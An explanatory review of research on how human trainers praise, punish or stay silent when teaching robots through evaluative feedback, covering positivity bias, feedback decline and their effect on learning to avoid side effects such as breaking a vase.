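# Positivity bias and trainer fatigue in human evaluative feedback to robots

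## How a robot learns from praise, punishment and silence

A household robot can learn from a trainer, a person who watches it work and presses one of two keys, "good" or "bad". Suppose the robot carries cups from the kitchen to the dining table, and its shortest route runs past a vase on the floor. After each move, the trainer can praise the move, punish it or stay silent. Such signals are called evaluative feedback because they mark what the robot did as good or bad but don't show what it should have done instead.

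People who train robots with evaluative feedback often praise more than they punish, and often respond less as a session goes on. Positivity bias is a tendency to give more praise, or less punishment, than the robot's behaviour warrants. Feedback decline is a fall in the rate of feedback during training. Trainer fatigue, which includes tiredness, boredom and lapsing attention, is one possible cause. Both tendencies should matter most when a robot has to learn from disapproval what it must not damage. How much they matter depends on how the learning algorithm handles each key press and the absence of one.

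Researchers still train robots with simple ratings. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which real people gave feedback to robots, and found that seven used binary or numerical ratings. They note that software has to convert any form of feedback into a reward score before the robot can learn from it.

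### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, whether it holds a cup, and whether a vase stands in the next square. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as moving forward or turning left. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the aim of training is to find a good one.

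A reward is a number that scores what just happened. If each step has a reward of −1, the shortest route to the table has the highest total. Because an action's benefits can come later, most reinforcement learners add up rewards over time, and the discount factor, written γ, sets how much later rewards count. The robot maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward and γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29 now. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

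### TAMER: predicting what the trainer will say

In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) proposed treating each of a trainer's key presses as a label on what the robot has just done. The robot learns to predict what feedback the trainer would give for a particular action in a particular state. The more obvious approach is to treat "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1 and have an ordinary reinforcement learner maximize the total.

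The fuller account by Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, sets out a loop that runs once per time step:

1. The robot reads off any feedback h that has arrived since the last step.
2. If h is not zero, it compares h with the feedback its model predicted for the recent action, and adjusts the model to shrink the error.
3. If h is zero, it leaves the model alone.
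4. It looks at the current state, predicts the feedback for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

For example, suppose the model has a single weight for "drives through the vase's square", which starts at 0, and each correction moves the weight by a fifth of the error. The robot drives through and the trainer presses "bad", so h = −1. The model had predicted 0, so the error is −1 and the weight drops to −0.2. If the prediction for the other route is still 0, this single punishment is enough to make the robot take that route next time.

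In fast tasks, the robot may act several times before the trainer presses a key. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each key press over recent time steps, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was responding to each one. They gave no credit to time steps less than 0.2 seconds old, since people cannot react that quickly. In a simulated driving task with an action roughly every 0.15 seconds, they spread the credit evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the key press.

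TAMER picks the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback and ignores future feedback, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone justify this by assuming that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term consequences before pressing a key. The method learns quickly when that assumption holds. Nine people used two keys to train it to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average. Slower methods that trained for thousands of games ended up far better.

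Knox and Stone skip the update when the trainer gives no feedback (h = 0), because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may have quit, satisfied with the result. This is sensible, but it means that a trainer who withholds praise to show displeasure has no effect on the model. They also found that the robot did not need to try actions at random. They attributed this to a good trainer punishing an undesired action until its predicted feedback falls below that of some alternative. Their explanation depends on the trainer being willing to punish. If the robot has settled on a bad action and the trainer stays silent, the prediction does not change and the robot repeats the action.

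A trainer's standards may also change during training. Knox and Stone expected people to demand more as the robot improves, so they called for a prediction model that can follow such changes. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for learning from real-time feedback, handles shifting standards by converting numerical ratings into comparisons between moments close together.

### Side effects and the penalty function

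*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as "reward replacement" because predicted human feedback takes the place of any task reward. The cup-carrying robot, by contrast, already has a reward from its designers for delivering cups quickly. That reward is suitable but incomplete, because it doesn't account for the vase.

A side effect is an undesired change to the surroundings that the robot's task description does not mention. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) formally define it as an event that occurs, with some probability, when the robot follows a particular sequence of states and actions in a particular environment. Their work on feedback deals with the simplest case, where the damage appears immediately after a single action. They consider only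 side effects that are unwelcome but tolerable, such as a dirty rug, and that do not stop the robot from finishing its task.

A penalty function is the robot's learned estimate of how bad the side effects of each action in each state are. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026) combines it with the task reward in a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = θ₁ · R_task(s, a) + θ₂ · R_penalty(s, a)

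Here s is the state, a is the action, and θ₁ and θ₂ are fixed weights that set the priority of the two goals. Both weights were 1 in the experiments. If the robot maximises R, then R_penalty has to be zero for a harmless action and negative for a harmful one. The experiments minimised costs instead, so the penalty was 0 for no side effect, 5 for a mild one and 10 for a severe one.

One of the test environments contains vases, and the robot should take the route with the lowest total. Each move adds 1, breaking a vase on carpet (a mild side effect) adds 5, and breaking one on a hard floor (a severe side effect) adds 10. Suppose the direct route takes 6 moves and breaks a vase, while the way round takes 12 moves and breaks none. On a hard floor the direct route totals 6 + 10 = 16, so the robot should go round. On carpet it totals 6 + 5 = 11, so the robot should break the vase. Some owners would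 object to that, and the remedy is a larger θ₂ or a larger penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid the weighted sum for this sort of reason. They rank the task first and let the user specify how much task performance the robot may give up to reduce side effects.

All of this requires the robot to know the penalties, which it does not at the start. In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, the learned model initially predicts "no side effect" for every action in every state. With every predicted penalty at zero, the direct route costs 6, so the robot takes it.

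Saisubramanian and colleagues turn a trainer's approval of an action into a penalty of 0 and disapproval into a fixed penalty k. Because the model's estimate starts at zero, approval initially only confirms it, and disapproval is needed to change it. Approval has some use later, when a model that has learned to avoid vases must also learn that an empty hallway is fine. A lenient trainer who objects only to severe damage gives the model no evidence that mild damage is bad.

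Silence can make the robot's estimate less accurate instead of leaving it unchanged. In one of the feedback formats that Saisubramanian and colleagues studied, the person watches the robot carry out its plan and interrupts when it does something unacceptable. The robot records every uninterrupted action as acceptable, so if it knocks over a vase and the trainer says nothing, it records that action as acceptable too.

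This research does not show that positivity bias makes robots break vases. In these methods, people usually give feedback in response to a question from the robot, and *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* explicitly assumes that any feedback the robot gets is immediate and accurate. The penalty learner depends on disapproval because of how it works, but the claim that ordinary trainers would give too little of it is inferred from other studies, in which people taught simpler things.

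### A model of the trainer

Predicting how much disapproval a robot will receive requires a description of both the trainer and the robot. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) give a compact description of the trainer in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. They had people train an on-screen animal, usually a dog, to run towards whatever was approaching from the edge of the screen, usually a rat. The trainers could reward, punish or do nothing.

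In the model, the trainer has a target policy in mind, so every action is either correct (it matches the policy) or wrong. The trainer first judges which it is, and gets this backwards with probability ε, the error rate. Then comes the decision whether to respond. After an action judged correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise praises. After an action judged wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes. Multiplying these through gives the probability of each response:

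| Response | After a correct action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

A correct action draws punishment, for instance, only if the trainer misjudges it (ε) and then also chooses to respond (1 − μ−).

Loftin and colleagues call a trainer with low values of both μ+ and μ− balanced. A reward-focused trainer has a low μ+ and a high μ−: praise for correct actions, mostly silence for wrong ones. Both types were common among their participants. For simulations they represented the first by μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.1 and the second by μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9, with ε = 0.05. That error rate is realistic, since they measured averages of 0.085 among volunteers and 0.034 in one group of paid online workers. The formulas then give:

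| Trainer (μ+, μ−) | Action | Praise | Punishment | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0.1, 0.1) | Correct | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Balanced (0.1, 0.1) | Wrong | 4.5% | 85.5% | 10% |
| Reward-focused (0.1, 0.9) | Correct | 85.5% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Reward-focused (0.1, 0.9) | Wrong | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |

The two trainers respond very similarly to correct actions, but the balanced trainer punishes wrong actions nine times as often as the reward-focused one. On average, a robot receives its first punishment after one or two wrong actions with a balanced trainer, and after ten or eleven with a reward-focused trainer. The reward-focused trainer's responses to wrong actions are also less reliable, and almost a third of them are mistaken praise, because the trainer punishes so rarely that slips of the finger make up a large share of the responses.

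A reward-focused trainer is about six times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a correct one, so silence suggests a mistake. Loftin and colleagues built learning algorithms that use this difference. A balanced trainer is equally likely to stay silent in either case, so the robot can't learn anything from that silence.

The model leaves out the strength and delay of feedback. It also keeps μ+ and μ− constant throughout a session, although some participants described changing their approach as the dog improved. Applying the model to side effects also requires assuming that the trainer's target policy includes going round the vase. A trainer who is thinking only about cups may judge the direct route correct and praise it.

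Even so, the model separates the two tendencies. Positivity bias raises μ− relative to μ+, so wrong actions draw silence more often than correct ones do. Feedback decline, in its simplest form, raises both as the session goes on. A trainer whose μ+ and μ− both rise from 0.1 to 0.6 remains balanced but ends up punishing only 38% of wrong actions. The model cannot represent another kind of positivity bias, in which a generous trainer mistakes wrong actions for correct ones more often than the reverse, because it uses a single ε for both kinds of mistake.

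Raw counts of key presses do not measure either μ. If a robot gets 90% of its actions right, an unbiased trainer will praise it about six times as often as they punish it. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a study of people training a TAMER learner, found that feedback increased early in training and then dropped dramatically, but a drop in the total could come from less praise, less punishment or both. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy called diminishing returns, in which the trainer gradually stops praising good actions once the learner has adopted them. This raises only μ+, because the trainer still punishes new mistakes as readily as before, so a robot that needs disapproval to learn about vases would lose very little.

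## How much more trainers praise than punish, and why

In an early study, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, to bake a cake. Trainers could drag the mouse up at any moment to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, and a longer drag made the message stronger. Sophie ran on an ordinary reinforcement learning program that treated each message as a reward. Participants trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone. On average, 69.8% of their messages were positive, or about 2.3 positive messages for every negative one.

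Most participants already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first explanation, that trainers praised more because Sophie got better at the task.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, put that early group at 16 of the 18. They then totaled the feedback from two earlier experiments with TAMER, in which 27 people taught it to play Tetris and 19 taught a simulated car to climb a steep hill by rocking back and forth. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers trained players that could not clear ten lines a game, and many of those players averaged less than one. All eight trainers still gave more praise than punishment.

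*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) mistakenly cites this result as 17% of the people who taught Tetris. Eight is 17% of all 46 trainers, but 30% of the 27 who taught Tetris. Both percentages show only how many trainers had a failing player, and all eight of those trainers mostly praised it.

People also lean towards praise when they speak. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) let 14 trainers say only "yes" or "no" to an on-screen robot that had to take a nut to a squirrel and avoid three bombs. The trainers thought a program was listening, but a second participant, who could hear them and did not know the task, was steering the robot. As a group, the trainers said "yes" significantly more often than "no". Individually, five of them did, and the other nine showed no significant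 imbalance. Knierim and colleagues had asked the trainers to speak as they would to a two-year-old, which may have made them gentler. "No" was rarer but louder, an emphasis that a robot would miss if it only counted words. The two words differed significantly in loudness for 13 of the 14 trainers.

### Why a high share of praise does not prove bias

Even an unbiased trainer will mostly praise a robot that does well. Loftin and colleagues simulated a balanced trainer and a reward-focused one. If a robot gets 72% of its actions right, 69.8% of the balanced trainer's feedback will be praise. The reward-focused trainer will give the same share of praise to a robot that gets only 17% right. The overall figure from Sophie's Kitchen could therefore come from unbiased trainers with a good robot or from very lenient trainers with a bad one.

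Looking only at the first quarter of training helps but isn't conclusive. Even a beginner in a kitchen takes some right actions, such as picking up the flour, and the published figures do not separate feedback on right actions from feedback on wrong ones.

Trainers in Sophie's Kitchen could also attach a message to an object, and 15 of the 18 sent positive messages about the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Thomaz and colleagues interpreted these messages as hints about what Sophie should pick up next, rather than praise. The 69.8% appears to include such hints, so it may overstate how much people praised what Sophie had done.

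Even an unbiased trainer would probably praise TAMER more than punish it, because TAMER repeats what the trainer has praised and drops what the trainer has punished. This explanation works less well for the eight failing Tetris players, which are the best evidence of bias in the TAMER data. But people were judging single moves, and even a failing player can place several pieces sensibly before a bad move spoils the game.

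It can also be hard to say which actions deserved punishment, because there may be more than one good way to do something. Some apparent leniency is a trainer recognising this. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues had 26 people judge recorded moves in the game Pac-Man, and compared them with a simulated teacher that punished any departure from one reliable way to win. By that standard, a person who approves of a different winning move is too generous. Yet the human judgements were more useful. On one board, a learner that used them averaged 462 points over 1,000 games, against 444 with the simulated teacher's judgements and 426 with none.

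### Studies that account for the robot's performance

Loftin and colleagues, whose participants taught an on-screen animal to chase away intruders, dealt with this problem by calculating the rate of silence separately for correct and wrong actions. They called a session balanced if the trainer responded to more than half of each kind, and reward-focused if the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions but less than half of the wrong ones. A punishment-focused session was the reverse, and an inactive one fell below half on both. They ran the experiment first with volunteers and then with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. The strategies differed sharply between the two groups:

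| Strategy | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Paid workers (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. The volunteers for the two studies came from a game design class, a computer science mailing list and two online dog-training communities, one of which was about training with positive reinforcement. In the first study, balanced sessions slightly outnumbered reward-focused ones, by 71 to 64. In the second, only four people had no experience of training dogs, and reward-focused sessions outnumbered balanced ones by 62 to 19 in the first half of training.

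The paid workers earned a bonus if the animal reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to supply as much information as possible. Loftin and colleagues also left out paid sessions in which the animal never reached 50% accuracy. That may have removed some reward-focused trainers, whose animals had less feedback to learn from.

These counts suggest that most people without a background in dog training punish mistakes fairly reliably. But when people do favour one kind of feedback, it is nearly always praise. Reward-focused sessions outnumbered punishment-focused ones by about 21 to 1 among the volunteers and 15 to 1 among the paid workers. The "balanced" label also allows some leniency, since a trainer who ignores 45% of mistakes and only 5% of correct actions counts as balanced.

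Another way to account for performance is to fix the learner's actions in advance. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues analysed the responses of 39 people who were training cartoon dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. The yard was a three-by-three grid. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house in the top right corner, and the other four squares were garden. Each person saw all 24 possible moves once, each made by a different dog. After each move, they had to choose a response on a scale from −1 to +1, marked with an electric shock, a scolding, doing nothing, praise and treats.

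Half of the 24 moves end in the garden, so a trainer who punished those moves and rewarded the others equally strongly would average zero. The participants averaged −0.03, which was not significantly different from zero, so by this standard they showed no positivity bias.

Some of the rewards were generous if a good move must also bring the dog closer to the house. Of the 12 moves that end outside the garden, four take the dog away from the house. A group of 16 people tended to reward any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. This leniency would slow a robot's learning of the route, but the robot could still learn that stepping into the garden is bad, because the same people punished it.

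The main difference from the other experiments may be that people had to respond. Only about 10% of responses were at or very near "doing nothing". In the other experiments, trainers could give no feedback after a mistake, and Loftin's reward-focused trainers mostly did this. Positivity bias may therefore depend heavily on how easy it is to give no feedback. This is an inference across different tasks, since none of these studies tested the same task with and without a required response.

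Some evidence also comes from physical robots. Lakatos, Gácsi and colleagues (2014) asked people to teach a robot not to knock over a bottle, in *Emotion Attribution to a Non-Humanoid Robot in Different Social Situations*. A hidden operator made the robot knock the bottle over three times and then avoid it twice, whatever the person did. Of the 44 people whose data the researchers analysed, 37 (84%) praised the robot aloud and 16 (36%) scolded it. The robot failed more often than it succeeded, so good performance cannot explain the gap.

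The gap between praise and disapproval depends on what counts as disapproval. Thirty people (68%) told the robot not to knock the bottle over, with words such as "no". If those warnings count, the share of people who praised the robot exceeds the share who disapproved by at most 16 percentage points. After the third knock, the operator made the robot lower its head and back away to imitate a guilty dog, which may have discouraged some people from scolding it. These figures show how many people used each response, not how often they used it.

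Toppling a bottle is much like breaking a vase, so this experiment comes closer to testing side effects than the others do. But Lakatos and colleagues had told people that the lesson was about the bottle. The owner of a cup-carrying robot would have to notice the bottle without a reminder, and the experiment does not show how many people would scold the robot in that case.

Eggers and colleagues tested whether people are even more lenient towards a cute robot. They recorded a robot arm, with a tablet attached to display a face, trying to pick up a soft toy and put it in a target position. One face had large eyes set low, like a baby's, and the other had smaller eyes set higher. Fourteen people watched four clips of each version, two of successes and two of failures, and could press a key for praise or punishment as often as they liked.

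People rated the cute face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the plain one 2.79, so the faces worked as intended. The ratio of praise to punishment averaged 2.65 for the cute robot and 1.71 for the plain one. Eggers and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. The p-value was 0.061, which means that if cuteness made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would appear about 6% of the time. Even with this test, the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.12. They describe the study as a pilot and say they cannot confidently claim that cuteness increases praise, although they went on to try an algorithm that changes some praise into punishment.

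The average ratios are also a poor guide to how biased people were. If one person praises four times for every punishment and another punishes four times for every praise, their ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average about 2.1 even though the two biases balance out. The plain robot's average of 1.71 could therefore occur with little or no overall lean towards praise. An unbiased trainer might also give some praise to a failed attempt, because a clip of a failure can contain good moments, such as a well-aimed reach before the arm drops the toy.

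### Why trainers hold back punishment

Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people treat a robot as a social being that needs encouragement, and that they may feel bad about punishing it. Participants in the cute-robot study did encourage both versions, and some remarked that the robot "is trying his best". Cederborg and colleagues cite an experiment in which trainers, once they had a separate button for encouragement, used the rating channel less for that purpose.

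If sympathy were the main cause, people should punish an arrow more readily than a dog. Loftin and colleagues tested this by showing paid workers different pictures of the learner. The share of reward-focused sessions was 14% with a dog, 10% with a robot, 9% with a snake and 12% with an arrow. The mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the dog and the robot, or between the snake and the arrow. Even with the arrow, six sessions were reward-focused and one was punishment-focused.

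They also tried a dog that cried out when the trainer punished it. Across two levels of bonus, 17 of 71 sessions (24%) with the crying dog were reward-focused, compared with 30 of 230 (13%) with a silent dog, as we would expect if trainers felt sympathy for the dog. However, their tests of these conditions found no significant differences, and they could not check whether people had their speakers on.

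Ho and colleagues found further evidence against squeamishness as the explanation. They repeated the garden experiment with 80 people and two scales. One scale ran from a shock to a biscuit, with a tap and a rub in between. The other used only words, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. The average response was about the same on both, so people seemed about as willing to shock a cartoon dog as to scold it harshly. They might be more reluctant to punish a real dog, or an expensive robot in their own home.

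A second possible reason is that people believe praise teaches better. Several participants in Sophie's Kitchen said so in interviews. Many dog trainers believe this too, and in Loftin's first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were significantly more likely to use a reward-focused strategy. Among the paid workers, those with such experience used this strategy about equally often for the dog and the robot, which is consistent with a habit they brought with them rather than a reaction to the learner's appearance. This explanation has the best statistical support of any for withheld punishment, but the evidence is a correlation from a study that deliberately recruited dog trainers. The correlation also cannot explain why people who have never trained an animal lean towards praise.

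People might also stop punishing because it seems to have no effect. Sophie did not visibly react to a negative message, and Thomaz and colleagues suspected that some trainers felt ignored. The researchers proposed having the robot undo its last action after a negative message, and a later version did so, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*.

This explanation is incomplete, because TAMER can change its behaviour after a single punishment and its trainers still gave mostly praise. But trainers do seem to notice which key affects the robot. In a later maze experiment by Knox and Stone, most trainers gave more punishment than praise when the robot valued future reward almost as much as immediate reward. Another trainer, whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9, reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and only the punishment key "worked".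 Positivity bias is therefore partly a response to the robot, and a different learning algorithm can reverse it.

The last explanation concerns what people think feedback is for. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, contrasted two possibilities. A trainer might use feedback as an incentive, expecting the learner to collect as much of it as possible, or as communication, to tell the learner which actions are right or wrong.

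The researchers used a loop in the garden task to test whether people treat feedback as communication or as payment. The dog takes three steps along the path, two steps through the garden and one step back to where it started. Someone who marks each step as right or wrong will give four rewards and two punishments. Someone who thinks of feedback as payment should avoid that pattern, because a dog that wants treats would walk the loop forever and never enter the house. Of the 39 participants, 36 gave more reward than punishment around the loop, which fits communication much better than payment.

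This does not by itself predict that trainers will punish less than they praise. Telling a learner that an action is wrong is a good way to communicate, and these same participants punished about as strongly as they rewarded. They also had little reason to think mild punishment would be useless. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates disapproval.

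Communication can explain why some trainers think they don't need to punish. If the learner understands that correct actions earn praise, it can infer from missing praise that something was wrong. One of Loftin's volunteers described giving only rewards, and said they "provided no opportunity for Reward" when the dog went the wrong way. That trainer was using silence as a correction, but a TAMER robot, which ignores silence, would have learned nothing from it.

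## How feedback changes during a session, and whether fatigue explains it

Several studies have found that trainers give feedback often at the start of a session and rarely later. The largest is *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, in which 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, spent up to 15 minutes using TAMER to train an agent to play Super Mario Bros. The researchers discarded the data of 63 people, most of whom had misunderstood the instructions, pressed keys at random or interrupted their relatives. For the other 498, they counted how many of every 200 game steps received feedback. In all four versions of the experiment, this count rose at first and then fell steeply. The versions differed in whether trainers saw a leaderboard and whether the researchers told them to train with facial expressions as well as the keys.

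*Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, a shorter account by Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), plots these counts up to step 2,800 on a scale that stops at 60, so even at the peak, trainers responded on average to no more than 30% of the steps. For the same pattern, both accounts cite two earlier TAMER studies, *How humans teach agents* by Knox, Glass and colleagues and *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* by Li, Hung and colleagues.

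The museum curve does not separate praise from punishment, although the totals were nearly even, with 107,395 instances of praise and 99,702 of punishment in the researchers' analysis of facial expressions. Trainers could press the space bar to stop training and watch Mario play, but they could not give feedback while watching. If the counts include steps spent watching, some of the decline may come from people watching the player they had trained.

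### Rising feedback in Sophie's Kitchen

In Sophie's Kitchen, Thomaz and colleagues' cake-baking game, trainers sent more messages per action over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected a decline. Trainers averaged 0.77 messages for each action Sophie took over the whole session, with a standard deviation of 0.18. By the third quarter, many were sending about one message per action or more. In interviews, people said they had sent more after realising that their messages were helping, even though Sophie did not react immediately.

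Thomaz and colleagues do not give the ratio for the last quarter, when a decline would be most likely. The ratio counts hints about what to do next as well as judgements.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Sophie's trainers chose when to stop, so anyone who was tired or satisfied could end the session. The museum visitors could also leave early, but they had a planned 15-minute slot and relatives training beside them, so someone who lost interest might have stayed without pressing anything. This difference could explain why feedback fell during sessions in one study and rose in the other, though neither study tests this.

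Thomaz and colleagues expected feedback to decline because of earlier results from Cobot, a program that chatted with people in an online text world called LambdaMOO. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes how Cobot acted every few minutes by proposing a topic, starting a word game or introducing two users to each other, and any user could reward or punish it. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Most users soon lost interest, with 218 of the 254 giving feedback 20 times or fewer.

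The average amount of feedback fell over the five months. It also fell for two of the most dedicated trainers, User M and User S, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. User M liked roll calls, a game people join if they agree with a statement, and the policy Cobot learned from User M chose roll calls 99% of the time. Isbell and colleagues concluded that satisfied users felt no need to keep rewarding correct actions or to punish an occasional mistake. They also noted that LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and could become irritated by a once-popular feature.

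Cobot is weak evidence about how feedback changes within a single training session, because its users gave feedback occasionally over five months rather than in one 15-minute sitting at a screen. The averages also appear to cover all of Cobot's actions, including those it took while a particular user was away. If so, the average would fall when users visited less often, even if they were just as responsive while present.

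### Four causes of a decline

Feedback might decline because trainers are tired, because they are satisfied, because they have started to judge the robot against its own past behaviour, or because they have given up on it. Suppose a robot has carried cups safely for ten minutes and then knocks over a vase for the first time. Whether the trainer punishes it depends on which of these causes is at work:

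| Cause of the decline | Likely response to a new mistake late in the session | What should bring feedback back |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Often silence, or a slow or mistaken key press | A rest |
| Satisfaction | Punishment, if the trainer is still watching and thinks the mistake matters | Poor performance |
| Policy-dependent feedback | Punishment, if the mistake is worse than the robot's usual behaviour | A change in behaviour, for better or worse |
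| Giving up | Silence | A visible reaction to feedback |

If a robot learns about vases from punishment, a tired trainer, who misses mistakes, should therefore hurt its learning far more than a satisfied one, who mainly stops praising. But satisfaction may also do some harm, because Isbell and colleagues' account suggests that satisfied users let small mistakes pass too.

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that people may tire of pressing buttons, but the study measured only the button presses, not tiredness. One of its observations fits poorly with simple exhaustion. Trainers began by teaching Mario to run to the right, which earns the most points. After a while, many moved on to harder behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns none, so Mario's scores dropped. Trainers would be unlikely to take on a harder lesson if they were tired, or if they were satisfied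 and had nothing left to teach.

Knox and colleagues tested one version of the satisfaction explanation. Some of them expected trainers to cut their feedback sharply once a TAMER learner seemed to be playing Tetris reasonably well. They compared 27 people who knew they were teaching the learner with 30 who thought they were critiquing a recording. If the expectation was right, only the teachers would cut back, because critics have no teaching to finish. The two groups gave feedback about equally often over 720 moves, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" over a difference by a factor of 4.67.

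This is decent evidence that trainers do not stop just because they think the teaching is done. It does not distinguish fatigue from policy-dependent feedback, because both groups watched a learning player for the same length of time and either cause would have affected them equally. Both groups also responded often, so there may have been little decline to explain.

Knox and colleagues had first asked people to press a key if the player had made a good or bad move. In their next experiment, they asked people to press a key if they felt it was necessary to reward or punish the player, and people gave less feedback. The wording could therefore account for some of the differences between studies. In the same experiment, successful trainers responded somewhat more often when the player deliberately made worse moves in response to their silence. This suggests that they had been able to respond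 more and had chosen not to, although the difference was only marginally significant.

Corrections can also decline when fatigue is impossible. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) used computer programs as teachers for a small robot car driving through simulated homes. The programs were designed to steer the car away from things such as doors, stairs and chairs, and corrected it only when its error exceeded a fixed threshold. The researchers expected corrections to stop once the car had improved, because fewer errors would exceed the threshold. In two of the three homes, the car never learned to match the programmed preferences closely, which they attributed to too high a threshold. A satisfied human who ignores minor damage would have much the same effect. However, these programs provided better actions or indicated what to avoid, which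 gives more information than praise and punishment do.

A decline in feedback is not always harmful. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to reach a target. When an action moved the hand further away, a simulated teacher could report a mistake, and the arm would undo the action and try another. The researchers varied the probability of this feedback from 0 to 0.99 and found no single best value. The best frequency changed as the arm became more skilled, so they recommend adjusting it during training. However, the arm practised the same skill throughout, while a household robot might already be excellent at carrying cups when it first encounters a vase, and would then need as much feedback as a beginner. The household example is an inference, since the study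 did not examine side effects.

The best evidence that people give up comes from Sophie's Kitchen. Many trainers attached messages to particular objects at first and then stopped. In interviews, many said these messages "did not seem to be working". They were right, because Sophie's program treated object messages like any others. The overall rate of messages rose over the same sessions, so people stopped using one kind of message while using the rest more.

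Isbell and colleagues designed Cobot to learn quickly because they expected users to lose interest if their training had no visible effect. Trainers could also lose interest in a robot that learns slowly about side effects. If it hits the vase again after two punishments, the trainer may reasonably conclude that the "bad" key does nothing. Nobody in these studies was punishing side effects, so this too is an inference.

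### Judging a robot against its past behaviour

Feedback is policy-dependent when people judge an action against how the robot has been behaving, rather than against a fixed standard. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports an experiment that tested whether people give feedback this way. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk trained a cartoon dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on any green squares. The researchers told each person that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

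Each person watched the dog make three trips and responded to every step with a slider. It ran from −50 to 50, with labels that included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats, and it started each time at "do nothing" in the middle. On the first two trips the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. On the third trip every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared responses to the first step of that trip, which was identical in all three groups:

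| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean response to the same step | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

The researchers model this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

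A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the robot takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the expected total reward if it behaves as usual from state s onward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive when the action is better than the robot's usual behavior and negative when it is worse. The same researchers based a learning algorithm called COACH on this idea.

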